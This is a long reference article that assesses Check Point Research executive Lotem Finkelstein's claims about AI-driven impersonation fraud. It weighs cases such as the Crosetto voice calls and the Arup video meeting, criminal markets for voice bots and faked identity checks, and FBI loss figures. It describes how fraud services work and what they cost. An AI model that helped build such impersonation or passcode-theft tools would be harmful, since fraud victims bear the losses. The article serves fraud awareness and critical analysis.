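# Lotem Finkelstein on deepfakes, voice cloning and AI-driven social engineering

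## Who Lotem Finkelstein is and what Finkelstein has claimed

Lotem Finkelstein is the vice president in charge of Check Point Research, the research arm of Check Point Software Technologies, a security company headquartered in Tel Aviv. Since 2025 Finkelstein has introduced the group's yearly AI Security Report, which describes how criminals and states use AI in attacks. In both editions so far, the AI Security Report argues that AI can now imitate a voice, a face or a live conversation so well that none of them proves who is on the other end of a call. People have long used these cues to recognise each other at a distance, and banks and employers rely on them too.

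Finkelstein was an officer in Israeli military intelligence from 2005 to 2012, according to The Org's career profile, *Lotem Finkelstein*, and held the rank of major, according to InfoconDB's conference speaker biography, also titled *Lotem Finkelstein*. Finkelstein then studied communication systems engineering at Ben-Gurion University and joined Check Point in March 2015, a year before finishing the degree. After working as a malware analyst and team leader, Finkelstein became head of the threat intelligence department in 2018. Finkelstein signed the 2025 report as director of Check Point Research and the 2026 report as vice president, a title still used in IntelFusions' *Check Point gateway hack ends in wiper attacks on Israel* (November 2026). Some older pages, such as SecurityInformed's *Lotem Finkelsteen*, spell the surname differently but describe the same career.

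### The basic terms

Check Point Research (2019) reported in a September 2019 weekly bulletin that attackers had used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuade the head of an energy company to send $243,000 to a fake supplier. The voice was a deepfake, which is audio, image or video made or altered with AI so that it appears to show a real person or event. Voice cloning means using recordings of a person to generate new speech in that person's voice. Live face-swapping software replaces a caller's face with another during a video call. The fraud was an example of social engineering, which means deceiving people into giving up money, information or access. Phishing is social engineering by fraudulent message, usually email, and voice phishing is done by phone.

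Many fraudsters want something smaller than a wire transfer, such as a one-time passcode, a short code that confirms a single login or payment. A caller who persuades a customer to read one aloud may get into the account. Other fraudsters use faked faces and documents to pass a know-your-customer check, the identity check that a bank or exchange makes before opening an account. Much of the writing in these schemes now comes from large language models, AI systems that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT. A common precaution is separate-channel verification, which means confirming a request through a contact route already known rather than the one by which it arrived.

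### Finkelstein's statements, 2020 to 2026

Finkelstein discussed fraudulent phone calls well before the AI reports. Global Security Mag's *Remote Workers Face Rise in Vishing Attacks* (2020) cites Finkelstein, then manager of threat intelligence, under the spelling "Finkelsteen", as saying that in voice phishing "the attacker controls the information channel" and puts extra pressure on the target. Attackers used calls to learn about a company, to back up a fraudulent text message, or as the core of the attack, which happened in that year's hijacking of Twitter accounts. Finkelstein told remote workers to verify whoever they were speaking to by phone, and did not mention AI.

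According to the unsigned research behind those remarks, the method then depended heavily on people. Check Point had investigated calls to an international corporation, which received six in three months. In one of them the caller posed as a real employee, and the investigators assumed that the attackers had picked this caller because her accent fitted the part. Criminal groups were recruiting fluent English speakers on hacking forums, probably to read from scripts with replies for several scenarios. Check Point considered skilled callers necessary, along with information about the target and a supply of phone lines. Much of what Check Point Research has claimed since 2025 is about AI taking over the caller's job.

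Check Point Research's first AI report, *AI Security Report 2025*, came out in April 2025. In its signed introduction, Finkelstein wrote that AI threats "are no longer theoretical" and that attackers exploit the technology both by improving their own methods and by targeting the people and organisations that adopt it. Finkelstein listed "autonomous and interactive social engineering across text, audio, and video" among the report's subjects, but did not say there that a voice or face had stopped proving identity. BetaNews' *Cybercriminals lure LLMs to the dark side* carried a bolder press quotation from the launch, which included a forecast of "digital twins", AI replicas that imitate how a person thinks and behaves as well as how they look and sound.

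In the report's unsigned chapter on social engineering, the writers concluded that a familiar face or voice "is no longer sufficient proof of identity" and that people should add further authentication. The company's press release, as reproduced in KBI.Media's *Check Point Research Launches AI Security Report*, made the much stronger claim that AI impersonation "bypasses even the most sophisticated identity verification systems". The chapter's evidence for that claim is mainly advertisements in which sellers offer to get customers past the checks of particular verification companies.

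In January 2026 Finkelstein said that AI was changing how attacks work as well as their volume. The second report, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), developed this idea. In the signed introduction, titled "When AI Stopped Assisting and Started Operating", Finkelstein wrote that a year earlier the group had described AI as a force multiplier that made existing techniques faster and cheaper, but that AI had now "crossed into the live attack chain". The clearest case in the chapters that follow is a breach of nine Mexican government agencies, in which one person typed 1,088 instructions and AI tools executed 5,317 commands across 34 sessions.

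That evidence concerns breaking into computers. Finkelstein's 2026 introduction has nothing about cloned voices or faked faces, and the shift from assisting to operating is a claim about intrusions first. The press quotation in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it's doing the break-in* has the same emphasis: the expertise barrier between capable attackers and the rest "is disappearing". (In the signed introduction it "has been compressing steadily", which is milder.)

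Impersonation has its own unsigned chapter in 2026, which contains a stronger and a weaker version of its central claim. The stronger version, near the beginning, is that live video, voices, faces and identity papers "can no longer be trusted as proof of identity". The weaker version, towards the end, is that none of them "can stand alone as proof anymore". This allows a familiar voice to count for something if something else supports it. It is also closer to the 2025 chapter and much easier to defend.

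Claims by other Check Point staff are easily mistaken for Finkelstein's. Ofir Israel, a vice president for threat prevention and AI products, interviewed by Angelo in *Check Point warns*, said that attackers can produce highly realistic voice phishing calls from only seconds of public audio. According to the unsigned 2025 chapter, ten minutes of samples is enough for convincing results with popular tools. Progress or a different choice of tool might explain the gap. Neither figure comes from Finkelstein's signed or quoted statements.

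### The maturity grid

Both reports contain a table that sorts faked communication by medium and by how much of the work AI does. This table, which this reference calls the maturity grid, is the most precise version of the warning. In offline generation, the attacker prepares the material beforehand. In real-time generation, AI produces or alters material during the exchange, typically with a person still taking part on the attacker's side. At the fully autonomous level, an AI system conducts the exchange with the victim by itself.

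| Medium | Offline | Real-time | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Emails or scripts written in advance | Replies generated during an exchange | AI holds the whole conversation |
| Audio | Recorded impersonations | A caller's voice altered live | AI speaks and responds unaided |
| Video | Deepfake videos made in advance | Live face-swapping or other alteration | AI generates an interactive video caller |

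The 2025 chapter's example of offline text is a blackmail campaign that Check Point's email product blocked. It sent thousands of messages with the same threat that time was running out, each worded differently to avoid detection. Check Point Research doesn't link a specific case to real-time text, but an investment fraud in the 2026 report plausibly fits. Victims joined chat groups of roughly 90 members, and the timing and wording of the messages showed that nearly all the members were AI-generated personas. The fraud could equally be classed as fully autonomous text. The example given for that category is a tool sold in criminal forums that holds conversations with several Telegram users at once.

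The first example in the audio row is extortion calls in which criminals pretend to have kidnapped a relative. Check Point Research does not specify whether the callers played recordings or altered their voices live, so even this placement is somewhat uncertain. The real-time example is a set of calls in the voice of Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister. The fully autonomous example is a telephone service, launched in January 2025, that handles many calls at once in many languages. Criminals mostly use systems of this type to extract one-time passcodes. A seller said the operators write "a skeleton of a speech" and the AI guides the target from there.

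A familiar use of offline deepfake video is the fake celebrity endorsement. An operation in Tbilisi, Georgia, used deepfakes of public figures such as Ben Fogle and Martin Lewis to promote cryptocurrency investments, and more than 6,000 people in the UK and Canada lost a total of $35 million. Check Point Research did not separate the videos' contribution from that of the rest of the operation. In an example of live face-swapping, a US-based engineer reported attempted identity theft during an online technical interview.

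The ninth cell of the grid would be a video caller whose face, voice and replies all come from software. In the 2026 report, Check Point Research described this as the one combination not yet seen. That finding covers criminal use and sale, and is weak evidence about whether anyone could build such a system. *Real Enough to Fool You*, a marketing post on Check Point's blog, says deepfake technology has advanced as far as "fully autonomous, real-time impersonation engines", but the grid supports that only for audio.

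The standard for filling a cell also changed between the editions. In the 2025 caption, a mark meant "already available in markets and exploited in the wild". In 2026 Check Point Research wrote that each combination except the ninth had appeared in an actual incident or was on sale as a tool. This standard is considerably weaker, because a combination can count if somebody advertised a tool for it, even without evidence that anyone tried it on a victim. Criminals also have good reason to exaggerate when selling to other criminals.

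In 2025 the support for fully autonomous audio was mostly commercial: advertisements, a conversation with a seller, and sample dialogues in Russian and Spanish. The 2026 chapter adds a newer service whose AI agents lead customers of Google, Microsoft and Coinbase through a scripted account-recovery call. Outside researchers documented the service, which is better evidence than a seller's claims, though Check Point Research gives no number of victims. The Crosetto calls, by contrast, are a reported attack on identifiable people. The grid counts both cells as filled and doesn't show how different their support is.

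### How Check Point made the reports, and what it sells

Check Point Research's *Exploring the State of AI in Cyber Security* (2025) says the first report drew on a study of the dark web, customer data from a Check Point product called GenAI Protect, a review of how the group's own researchers use AI, and help from experts elsewhere in the company. Only the customer data are systematic measurements, and they have little to do with impersonation. They show, for example, that 1 in 80 prompts sent to AI services from company devices carried a high risk of leaking sensitive data. For deepfakes, the writers relied on criminal advertisements and press reports.

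The second report has the same division. Finkelstein's introduction says the report is based on incidents, telemetry and original case studies, but the identity chapter describes its cases of voice and video fraud as "all from public reporting". (The investment fraud with the fake chat groups is an exception, because Check Point Research investigated it directly.) A newspaper article and a Check Point chapter that cites it therefore count as one source, even when later writers list both.

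Check Point also sells protection against the threats it describes. The 2025 report closes with a chapter on the company's products, including the one that supplied the customer data, and with the advice "Attackers automate with AI, and so should you." Check Point Research announced the second report on 14 July 2026, and just over two weeks later the company launched a firewall dedicated to AI. *Mixed results for Check Point* (Shiri Habib-Valdhorn, 2026), in the Israeli business paper Globes, reported the launch and quarterly revenue of $674 million. Check Point gains when customers believe a threat is common and growing, so its claims about frequency need support from other sources, though this interest doesn't make the findings false.

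Check Point's publications also show signs of restraint. In 2024 Check Point Research examined malware whose sellers advertised AI-powered text recognition and found that it used ordinary, older machine learning. In 2026 it reported that the market for purpose-built criminal language models had shrunk because buyers found them weak, a relatively unalarming finding for a security vendor to publish. IntelFusions called it unusual for a vendor to document an intrusion through its own product in as much detail as Finkelstein did in November 2026.

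Case reports, advertisements and experiments provide different kinds of evidence about the warning. A well-documented fraud shows that a technique worked at least once, and sometimes how. It cannot show how common such fraud is, because victims who never notice or never complain are not counted. Victims who report an AI voice may also be guessing from how convincing the caller was. Forum monitoring shows what sellers offer and charge, but not whether the product works or how many people buy it. Experiments can measure how often listeners or viewers mistake a fake for the real thing under controlled conditions, but they cannot easily reproduce the pressure on a tired employee whose supposed boss wants a payment within the hour.

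The weaker and stronger versions of the identity claim therefore need different evidence. A few solid cases are enough to show that a voice or face alone does not prove who someone is, because each is a counterexample. Showing that a familiar voice has lost most of its value as evidence requires knowing how often people encounter fakes and how often they fall for them.

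## Reported cases, from the Crosetto calls to faked video meetings

### The Crosetto calls

In the first week of February 2025, callers claiming to work for Guido Crosetto, Italy's defence minister, asked some of the country's richest families for money to ransom journalists kidnapped in the Middle East. The journalists did not exist. Bloomberg's *Italian elite targeted by scammers using AI voice impersonation* pointed out that the story was well timed, because Iran had freed a real Italian journalist, Cecilia Sala, only weeks earlier. The callers targeted the fashion designer Giorgio Armani, Patrizio Bertelli of Prada, Marco Tronchetti Provera of the tyre maker Pirelli, and Massimo Moratti, an oil businessman who once owned the football club Inter Milan. The Italian news agency ANSA (2025) also named Diego Della Valle, the Del Vecchio, Beretta, Aleotti and Caprotti families, and a member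 of the Caltagirone family.

The first contact usually came from a "Giovanni Montalbano", who posed as a ministry official or a general. Stefano Orsini, security manager of the Del Vecchio family's eyewear company EssilorLuxottica, described one such call in an Italian press report kept by the AI Incident Database. Montalbano asked for the company's top management and an urgent call back on a Belgian number, saying the minister was in Belgium for a delicate NATO meeting. The callers asked for about €1 million to be sent to a bank account in Hong Kong, according to Euronews (2025). They promised that the Bank of Italy would repay the money, according to the law firm Bacciardi Partners' *Scam against Italian entrepreneurs* (2025).

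The fraud came to light when a businessman friend rang Crosetto to ask why the minister's secretary had wanted his mobile number. Crosetto's staff confirmed that none of them had called. Then an entrepreneur Crosetto did not know contacted him. He had already wired a large sum after speaking to someone he believed was the minister. Crosetto informed the police and made the fraud public on X.

Moratti is the only person known to have paid. He made two transfers of just over €470,000 each, according to L'Unione Sarda's *Fraud in the name of Minister Crosetto*, though ANSA put the total slightly higher, at €980,000. The callers allegedly asked him for another million, and L'Unione Sarda's *The scam in the name of Crosetto* says they kept ringing after he had reported them. LaPresse (2025) reported on 12 February that Milan prosecutors had traced the money to the Netherlands and frozen it. Eight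 days later, it was being returned to him. The prosecutors placed two Dutch account holders, aged 50 and 60, under investigation for criminal association aimed at aggravated fraud. By then investigators had interviewed everyone who had spoken to the fake minister or fake staff, but they were still looking for the organisers.

The evidence that software produced the minister's voice is weaker than the headlines suggest. The closest to an official statement is in ANSA's *Two probed over Crosetto fraud case* (2025), which uses the phrase "AI-generated fake voice" in a sentence attributed to judicial sources in Milan. A week later, ANSA's summary of the witness interviews mentioned the fake minister's voice but not AI. Bacciardi Partners thought AI "probably" played a part. *Artificial Intelligence Scam* (2025), from the Romanian radio station Europa FM, reported that police were looking into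 a real-time AI voice filter as one possibility. Moratti said that "it all seemed absolutely true", which is good evidence that the callers were convincing but not of how they did it. None of these accounts mentions a forensic analysis of the voice, or a recording that would allow one.

Check Point Research was therefore right to write in 2025 that the fraudsters "reportedly" used live voice deepfakes, though the marketing post on Check Point's blog left out "reportedly". Several people seem to have had real conversations with the supposed minister, which would be hard to do with recorded clips. If the callers did use voice cloning, they probably generated the speech during the call, but a human mimic could also explain the testimony.

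Another detail in the 2025 chapter looks wrong. Check Point Research wrote that at least one deceived victim "knew the minister", but Crosetto described the man who had paid as a stranger. Both were presumably describing Moratti, the only known payer. The discrepancy matters for the warning about familiar voices because a friend can compare a caller with years of conversation, while a stranger has only a politician's television appearances to go on. The Crosetto calls show that a famous voice is poor proof of identity to someone who has never met the speaker, but they are much weaker evidence that a clone can fool a friend.

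### Arup and the meaning of "live"

The costliest faked meeting in the 2025 report took place in early 2024. An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent about £20 million to fraudsters after a video conference with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee had suspected phishing when the first message asked for help with a secret transaction, but seeing and hearing the others on screen overcame that suspicion.

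Check Point Research classified the case as real-time video manipulation and wrote that the criminals impersonated executives "during a live video call". But Baron Chan, the senior Hong Kong police officer who briefed reporters that February, said he believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos in advance and used AI to add fake voices. The figures on screen asked the employee for a self-introduction, gave orders and ended the meeting abruptly, without any real conversation.

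If the police are right, the deepfake was recorded in advance and played during a live call. The case would then belong under offline video in Check Point's maturity grid, with the celebrity advertisements, and the real-time video cell would lose its only large theft, of £20 million. The remaining evidence for that cell is the engineer's report of a face-swapping job candidate, the face-swapping tools on sale in criminal forums, and a case in which someone used AI audio and video tools in live chats to pose as a porn star and coerced dozens of men into sexual crimes. The authorities detained that attacker and at least four of the contacts.

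Even with the correction, the argument that a face on a screen proves little still holds. If anything, it is more uncomfortable, since the thieves succeeded with the simpler technique. But the practical lesson changes, because an unexpected question can expose recorded footage, whereas someone using a live face-swap can answer it.

### The Tbilisi call centre

The Tbilisi investment fraud also used recorded deepfakes, and files leaked from the call centre show what they contributed. The Swedish broadcaster SVT and the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, a network of investigative journalists, shared the files with other newsrooms. According to The Guardian's *Deepfakes, cash and crypto* (2025), 85 call handlers and support staff in three offices took $35 million from at least 6,179 people, starting in May 2022. Check Point Research placed all these victims in the UK and Canada.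 The Guardian, however, reported that nearly a third of the money came from the UK and that Canada had the second-largest group of victims, and the call centre also employed German, Spanish and Arabic speakers.

Marketers placed the deepfake advertisements on social media and earned between $500 and $1,750 for each person who made a first deposit. One victim, whom the Guardian calls Mark, watched a doctored clip of the broadcaster Ben Fogle, left his details and paid £250. Within a month he had handed over £27,000.

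Human callers handled the steps in between. An agent called "Liliana" chatted with Mark about her children and his girlfriend. Software showed him a trading account with large, fictitious profits. When victims tried to withdraw such profits, the agents first demanded payment of invented taxes and fees. Another victim, a former London Stock Exchange employee, spent more than 135 hours on the phone with the group and lost £162,000.

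Most of the money depended on those conversations. By a rough calculation, if all 6,179 people had stopped after a first deposit of about $250, the group would have collected around $1.5 million, less than 5% of the $35 million it took. The advertisements still mattered, because victims often cited the deepfakes as their reason for going ahead, and without a first deposit the agents would have had nobody to press for more. JAMnews' *Fraudulent call centre industry in Georgia* describes the same bait as common among the country's call centres. But the $35 million is what the whole operation earned, and most of its methods would have been familiar to a telephone fraudster in the 1990s.

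Check Point's blog post nevertheless attributed the sum to "deepfake video scams" in "two high-profile cases in the UK and Canada", when there was only one operation. The leak also covered a second network, with at least 480 employees according to the British consumer organisation Which?, but the Guardian put that network's takings at an estimated $240 million, so it cannot be the second case. Check Point most likely mistook two countries for two cases.

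### Rubio, UNC1069 and the New York indictment

In the summer of 2025, somebody imitated Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, in voicemails to foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. Goldman (2025), in *How a deepfake of Marco Rubio exposed the alarming ease*, attributed the account to a senior US official and a State Department cable dated 3 July. The impostor was reportedly seeking sensitive information or access to accounts. The voicemails were recordings, and therefore offline audio. Goldman wrote that cloning a voice for such messages takes 15 to 30 seconds of speech.

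No public evidence suggests that any recipient was fooled. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Goldman that the attempt failed because "it missed the right moment of human vulnerability", not because it was badly made. She may be right, but nobody has published anything about why the recipients didn't respond. They may have thought it odd for a secretary of state to approach them that way.

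Attackers also use faked video meetings to install malware. In February 2026 Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, described an intrusion at a cryptocurrency company by a group it calls UNC1069 and links to North Korea. The attackers wrote from an executive's hijacked Telegram account and invited the victim to what looked like a Zoom meeting. There the victim saw what appeared to be a deepfake video of another cryptocurrency company's chief executive. The attackers then claimed the sound wasn't working and supplied a "fix" that installed their software. Mandiant said it could not recover forensic evidence that AI had produced the video.

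That caution was sensible. In 2025, the security company Kaspersky had investigated similar meetings, which it attributed to another North Korean group, BlueNoroff. It found that the other "participants" were recordings of real people, secretly filmed when they fell for the same trick.

The most recent large case has so far led only to charges. On 5 November 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. The charges are wire fraud, aggravated identity theft, money laundering and related conspiracies. Police arrested Soall and Hazan in Spain and Sheetrit in the UK, and extradition requests for all three are pending. According to ABC News' *Trio used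 AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the alleged fraud ran from July 2024 to February 2026 and cost companies more than $129 million. Prosecutors itemise losses from two hospital systems, a bank, a mutual fund company, a financial technology firm and a pet food maker, which add up to about a quarter of that total.

The Associated Press's *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) describes the alleged method. An employee, often in accounting, received an email in the chief executive's name requesting help with a confidential transaction. The defendants allegedly followed up with a phone or video call, using AI to mimic the chief executive's voice and sometimes face. The supposed chief executive then referred the employee to another impostor, who posed as a lawyer at a major firm and gave instructions for the transfer. Prosecutors say that Soall mainly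 played British lawyers and kept a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call".

If the allegations are true, the script shows that much of this scheme was acting. An employee who had never spoken to the lawyer could not have recognised the lawyer's voice, so cloning it would have added little to that part of the deception. It is also unclear how the chief executives were imitated. Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), a summary on a small news site, notes that the prosecutors' release names no tools and does not explain the technique. Until a trial produces recordings or software, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the video calls used live face-swapping or footage prepared in advance, as police believed was the case at Arup.

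Edelson (2026), in *Fake CEOs, stolen millions*, describes an attempted fraud at a New York investment firm. In October 2024, an employee received a message from the supposed chief executive about a secret deal, asking them to sign a nondisclosure agreement and contact a lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Edelson mentions no cloned voice in this case.

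### Failures, and what a human could have done

Several of these reports give some idea of how often such frauds fail. Associated Press says the New York defendants allegedly targeted thousands of companies, while Edelson reported in Hebrew for Ynet that the money came from dozens. That would mean a success rate of a few per cent at most. But a company may count as a target because of a single email that nobody answered, which doesn't show how employees react to a cloned voice. No one has reported the more useful figure, the share of people who paid after hearing the fake chief executive.

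In Italy, one of ten named individuals and families paid. The Berettas immediately suspected fraud. This count also leaves out anyone who didn't come forward. Failed attempts usually become news only when the target is famous, as in 2024, when an executive became suspicious of a caller posing as Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna.

It is even harder to establish whether the Italian scam succeeded because of AI, and an older French case gives reason to doubt it. In 2015 and 2016, a gang posing as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then France's defence minister, contacted wealthy people and asked for money to free hostages in the Middle East. On video calls, an accomplice wore a silicone mask and sat in a fake ministerial office. The gang took more than €50 million, about fifty times as much as was taken in the Italian case, using an almost identical plot and no AI. A Paris court convicted the gang's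 leader, Gilbert Chikli, in 2020.

A good mimic can learn one minister's voice. But the New York defendants allegedly approached thousands of companies, each with a different chief executive, and some of the employees they called would have known their boss's voice. No impersonator could learn that many voices. If cloning gave the defendants anything a human mimic could not, it was probably the ability to switch quickly between voices.

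## What criminal markets and fraud data show

Switching quickly between voices saves labour, which is the main concern of Check Point's economic argument about AI and fraud. Check Point Research wrote in its unsigned 2025 chapter on social engineering that online fraud relies on both quality and quantity. A badly written blackmail email can still make money if it reaches millions of people and a tiny fraction pay. A skilled phone call presumably works on a larger share of targets, but somebody fluent in the victim's language has to call each victim individually. AI weakens this trade-off because software can write and speak languages the criminals don't know and hold many conversations at once. If the argument is right, the effects should show up in fraud statistics as well as in advertisements.

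### Phishing in any language

The main text example is the campaign of thousands of sextortion emails (threats to release sexual material) that each reworded the same warning. One version was "The hourglass is nearly empty for you". Email filters usually check for harmful links, infected attachments or text that matches earlier spam. Sextortion emails typically have no links or attachments, only a cryptocurrency address for the payment, and matching their text to known messages doesn't work well when no two are alike. Check Point's product still blocked the campaign, so rewording seems to make detection harder but not impossible.

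Criminals can buy ready-made tools for AI-driven social engineering. In 2025 Check Point Research described a spam tool with ChatGPT built in, which cost $500 a month, and another tool that searched hijacked mailboxes for invoices and changed the bank details. A year later, it described a more complete phishing service. After a customer breaks into a mailbox, a language model searches it for financial information and drafts a fraudulent email in the owner's writing style. Another model handles translation. The service can also plant a fake calendar invitation so that the request for money seems expected.

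Recipients have little reason to suspect a message that sounds like a colleague and fits the calendar, and the fraudster doesn't need to speak the language. But Check Point Research gives no figures for how many customers the service has or how often the imitation works.

The best independent measurement of AI-written fraud covers email. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with the security company Barracuda to analyse unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Nobody can be certain whether software wrote a particular email, so the researchers assumed that people had written all the emails sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and counted any of these that their detector flagged as false alarms. They then used the false-alarm rate to estimate the share of later emails that were AI-written. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your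 inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that by April 2025 AI was writing 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise messages, in which a fraudster typically poses as a superior or colleague to obtain a payment.

Criminals had therefore adopted AI fastest where volume matters most. The researchers also found spam emails that looked like reworded copies of one another, much like those in the sextortion campaign. AI-written emails were more formal than human ones and had fewer mistakes, but they were no more urgent. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly improving their emails, not changing their strategies.

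The study can't settle the claim about languages. Most recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken, and criminals could probably already hire writers more easily in English than in any other language. Any large change would be more likely to appear in smaller languages. The data also include only emails that Barracuda detected, so they leave out any AI-written messages good enough to evade detection.

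The 14% figure may also be out of date. Asaf Cidon, who co-wrote the study, said in Columbia Magazine's *The Deepfake Scam Era Is Upon Us. Here’s How to Get Ready* (2026) that business email compromise costs more than ordinary phishing because criminals often break into a company's network first to study its finances and reporting lines. The mailbox-searching service that Check Point Research described in 2026 automates part of that work.

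### Automated callers and their prices

Phone fraud takes more labour than email, so automation could save more. The automated call systems in the 2025 chapter cost about $20,000, including training and support, or about $500 plus $1.50 a minute. Check Point Research doesn't specify whether the $500 is a single payment or a recurring one. If the customer pays it once, the two prices meet when

500 + 1.50 × minutes = 20,000

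which gives 13,000 minutes, or about 217 hours of calls. Below that, paying by the minute is cheaper. A system making ten calls at once would get there in less than 22 hours.

At $1.50 a minute, an hour of talk costs $90, far more than most call-centre workers earn. The software is not obviously cheaper than a person, although Check Point Research wrote that it "dramatically" reduces the need for qualified operators. The customer gains flexibility, because the system can switch languages or double its calls without new staff. Buying the system outright makes more sense for a large operation, since the purchase price works out at $20 an hour after 1,000 hours of calls, assuming no other running costs.

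Check Point Research doesn't give a success rate, so it's unclear whether either price is a good deal. Suppose a call lasts three minutes and costs $4.50. If one person in a hundred reads out a usable one-time passcode, each passcode costs $450. If one in a thousand does, it costs $4,500, which is more than many bank accounts contain.

The newer service in the 2026 report lets one operator run several of these passcode calls at once, with AI voice agents doing all the talking. *AI Security 2026* (2026), from the British security company Sophos, also describes advertisements for voice bots, with favourable reviews suggesting that the bots imitate human tone and rhythm convincingly. Reviews are slightly better evidence than advertisements, but sellers can write them too.

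Passcode callers generally don't need to clone anyone's voice, because they pose as support staff whom the victim has never met. These services are therefore little evidence of whether people can still trust the voice of a friend or a boss, but they do show that a caller who speaks fluently and responds sensibly may not be human.

Phone fraud is growing. The *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) from the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry association, found that voice phishing rose by 20% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Phishing by text message rose by 40% over the same period, so better AI voices can't be the whole explanation. Sophos cites figures from Mandiant in which 11% of intrusions began with voice phishing and 6% with email phishing. Neither set of figures separates AI callers from human ones.

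### Faked identity checks and invented investors

In 2025, sellers of faked know-your-customer checks charged about $70 for a simple AI-generated image. They would typically complete the whole check for around $350 in Europe and the former Soviet states, or up to $500 in the US and Canada. Some sellers who targeted the largest verification companies asked for a percentage of the money in a hijacked account. These offers are a little more credible than those with a fixed price, because a seller who is paid only on success presumably expects to succeed. Customers still take a considerable risk, since a seller with access to the account could empty it.

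A court case provides firmer evidence. Check Point Research reported in 2026 that the operator of an online service had pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 AI-generated identity documents, which enabled customers to pass checks at banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. The plea confirms that there is a market for such fakes, but it doesn't show that they pass "easily", as the 2026 chapter claims, because that depends on how many the banks and exchanges rejected.

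The OPCOPRO investment fraud shows how AI might replace human accomplices, since most of the roughly 90 members in each chat group were fake. Text messages and advertisements drew victims into WhatsApp or Telegram groups, where supposed experts and fellow investors celebrated winning trades every day. The fraudsters also offered mobile apps, which were available at the time from Google's and Apple's official stores. The apps could not trade and only displayed invented balances from a remote server. The fraudsters registered at least five websites in the last five months of 2025 and worked in several languages.

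Playing that many characters by hand would take a sizeable staff. Besides the telltale messages, Check Point Research noted that the members' profile photos had no history online. That is reasonable evidence of AI, though less direct than finding the software. Check Point Research didn't report the number of victims or their losses, so it isn't known whether the fake crowd worked better than a few human con artists.

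Sophos investigated a similar fraud that relied on people. A British victim spent months receiving "lessons" on a messaging app about a fake AI-powered investment platform, and lost hundreds of thousands of pounds. Several personas befriended the victim in group chats, and Sophos found that a different person ran each one, apparently following a script. When the victim worried about keeping almost £20,000 in cash at home, the group sent a courier to collect it within 24 hours. Scammers with advanced tools still need staff too. According to the 2026 Check Point report, scam compounds in Southeast Asia hire people to appear on video calls using face-swapping software.

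### How far to trust the sellers

There is reason to distrust sellers in criminal markets, because some have advertised malware with exaggerated claims about AI and some have sold weak language models built only for criminals. One of those language model services had more than 19,000 paying customers, whose payment details became public after a breach, so even strong sales don't show that a product works.

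Criminals still have access to good AI despite the failure of that market. Most serious users went back to mainstream commercial models because those perform better. In the forums, Sophos found some criminals who dismissed AI and others who worried that it would take their work.

Sophos concluded that AI-assisted social engineering had moved "from experimental to operational". The accompanying examples are mostly advertisements for voice bots, romance-fraud personas and synthetic profile pictures, which are better evidence that these tools are for sale than that criminals are using them. Sophos also points out that AI assistance often leaves no trace investigators can see, and that the true amount is probably higher than any company can prove. That is plausible, but the lack of traces also makes the claim hard to test. Cidon was more cautious in February 2026, calling the reports of criminal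 deepfake attacks "mostly anecdotal" and saying that reliable, up-to-date public statistics didn't exist. His group was trying to work out how to collect them.

### What the FBI's figures measure

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which gathers reports from the public, comes closest to providing a national count. Its annual report for 2025 was the first with a section on AI. According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), people submitted more than a million complaints that year and reported losses of $20.877 billion. Roughly 2% of the complaints (22,364) and 4% of the losses ($893 million) were related to AI.

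Most AI-related losses, $632 million, came from investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. That is about 7% of the $8.6 billion lost to investment fraud of all kinds. All other AI-related crimes, including scams that use fake executives or relatives' cloned voices, accounted for $261 million. Even if all of that came from fake executives, it would be less than a tenth of the $3 billion that IC3 recorded for business email compromise.

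SecureWorld called the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and the FBI has also said its AI totals may be too low. But the count can also be too high, because it depends on complaints that refer to AI. Someone who lost money to the fake platform that Sophos investigated could truthfully mention AI in a complaint, even though humans ran all the personas. Scams that merely promise AI trading profits may explain part of the $632 million.

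In the 2026 identity chapter, Check Point Research wrote that the FBI "attributes more than $250 million in losses to voice-enabled fraud alone". The sentence does not link to an FBI document. An earlier link in the passage leads to Check Point Research's *Cyber Security Report 2026* (2026), but the figure does not appear on the report's web page.

Check Point Research's figure probably comes from the FBI's *Account Takeover Fraud via Impersonation of Financial Institution Support*, a public warning from November 2025, although only the date and the size of the number connect the two. The FBI reported more than 5,100 complaints and over $262 million in losses since January to criminals who took over bank, payroll and health savings accounts. The criminals reached victims through text messages, phone calls, emails and fraudulent websites. If this is the source, Check Point Research attributed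 the losses from all four channels to voice.

The FBI warning also doesn't mention AI. It describes callers who posed as bank employees and asked for passcodes, and some who passed the victim to an accomplice posing as a law enforcement officer, all of which people can do without AI. Check Point Research followed the $250 million figure with a discussion of how generative AI makes such attacks more effective, so a reader could easily assume the figure involved AI voices, though Check Point Research did not explicitly claim this.

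### Were digital twins "just around the corner"?

In the 2025 press quotation, Finkelstein said digital twins were "just around the corner". A twin must think and behave like the person as well as sound like them, so a cloned voice reading a fraudster's script doesn't qualify. The system would have to imitate a particular real person, hold a live conversation without an operator, and answer unexpected questions much as that person would. One reasonable test is whether a close colleague could discuss shared work with it for half an hour without noticing. Because Finkelstein was warning about crime, confirming the forecast would also require a documented fraud or a working criminal product, since a laboratory demonstration would show only that a twin can be built.

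Several techniques in use or on sale by 2026 have some of these features:

| Technique | Imitates a particular person? | Converses without an operator? |
|---|---|---|
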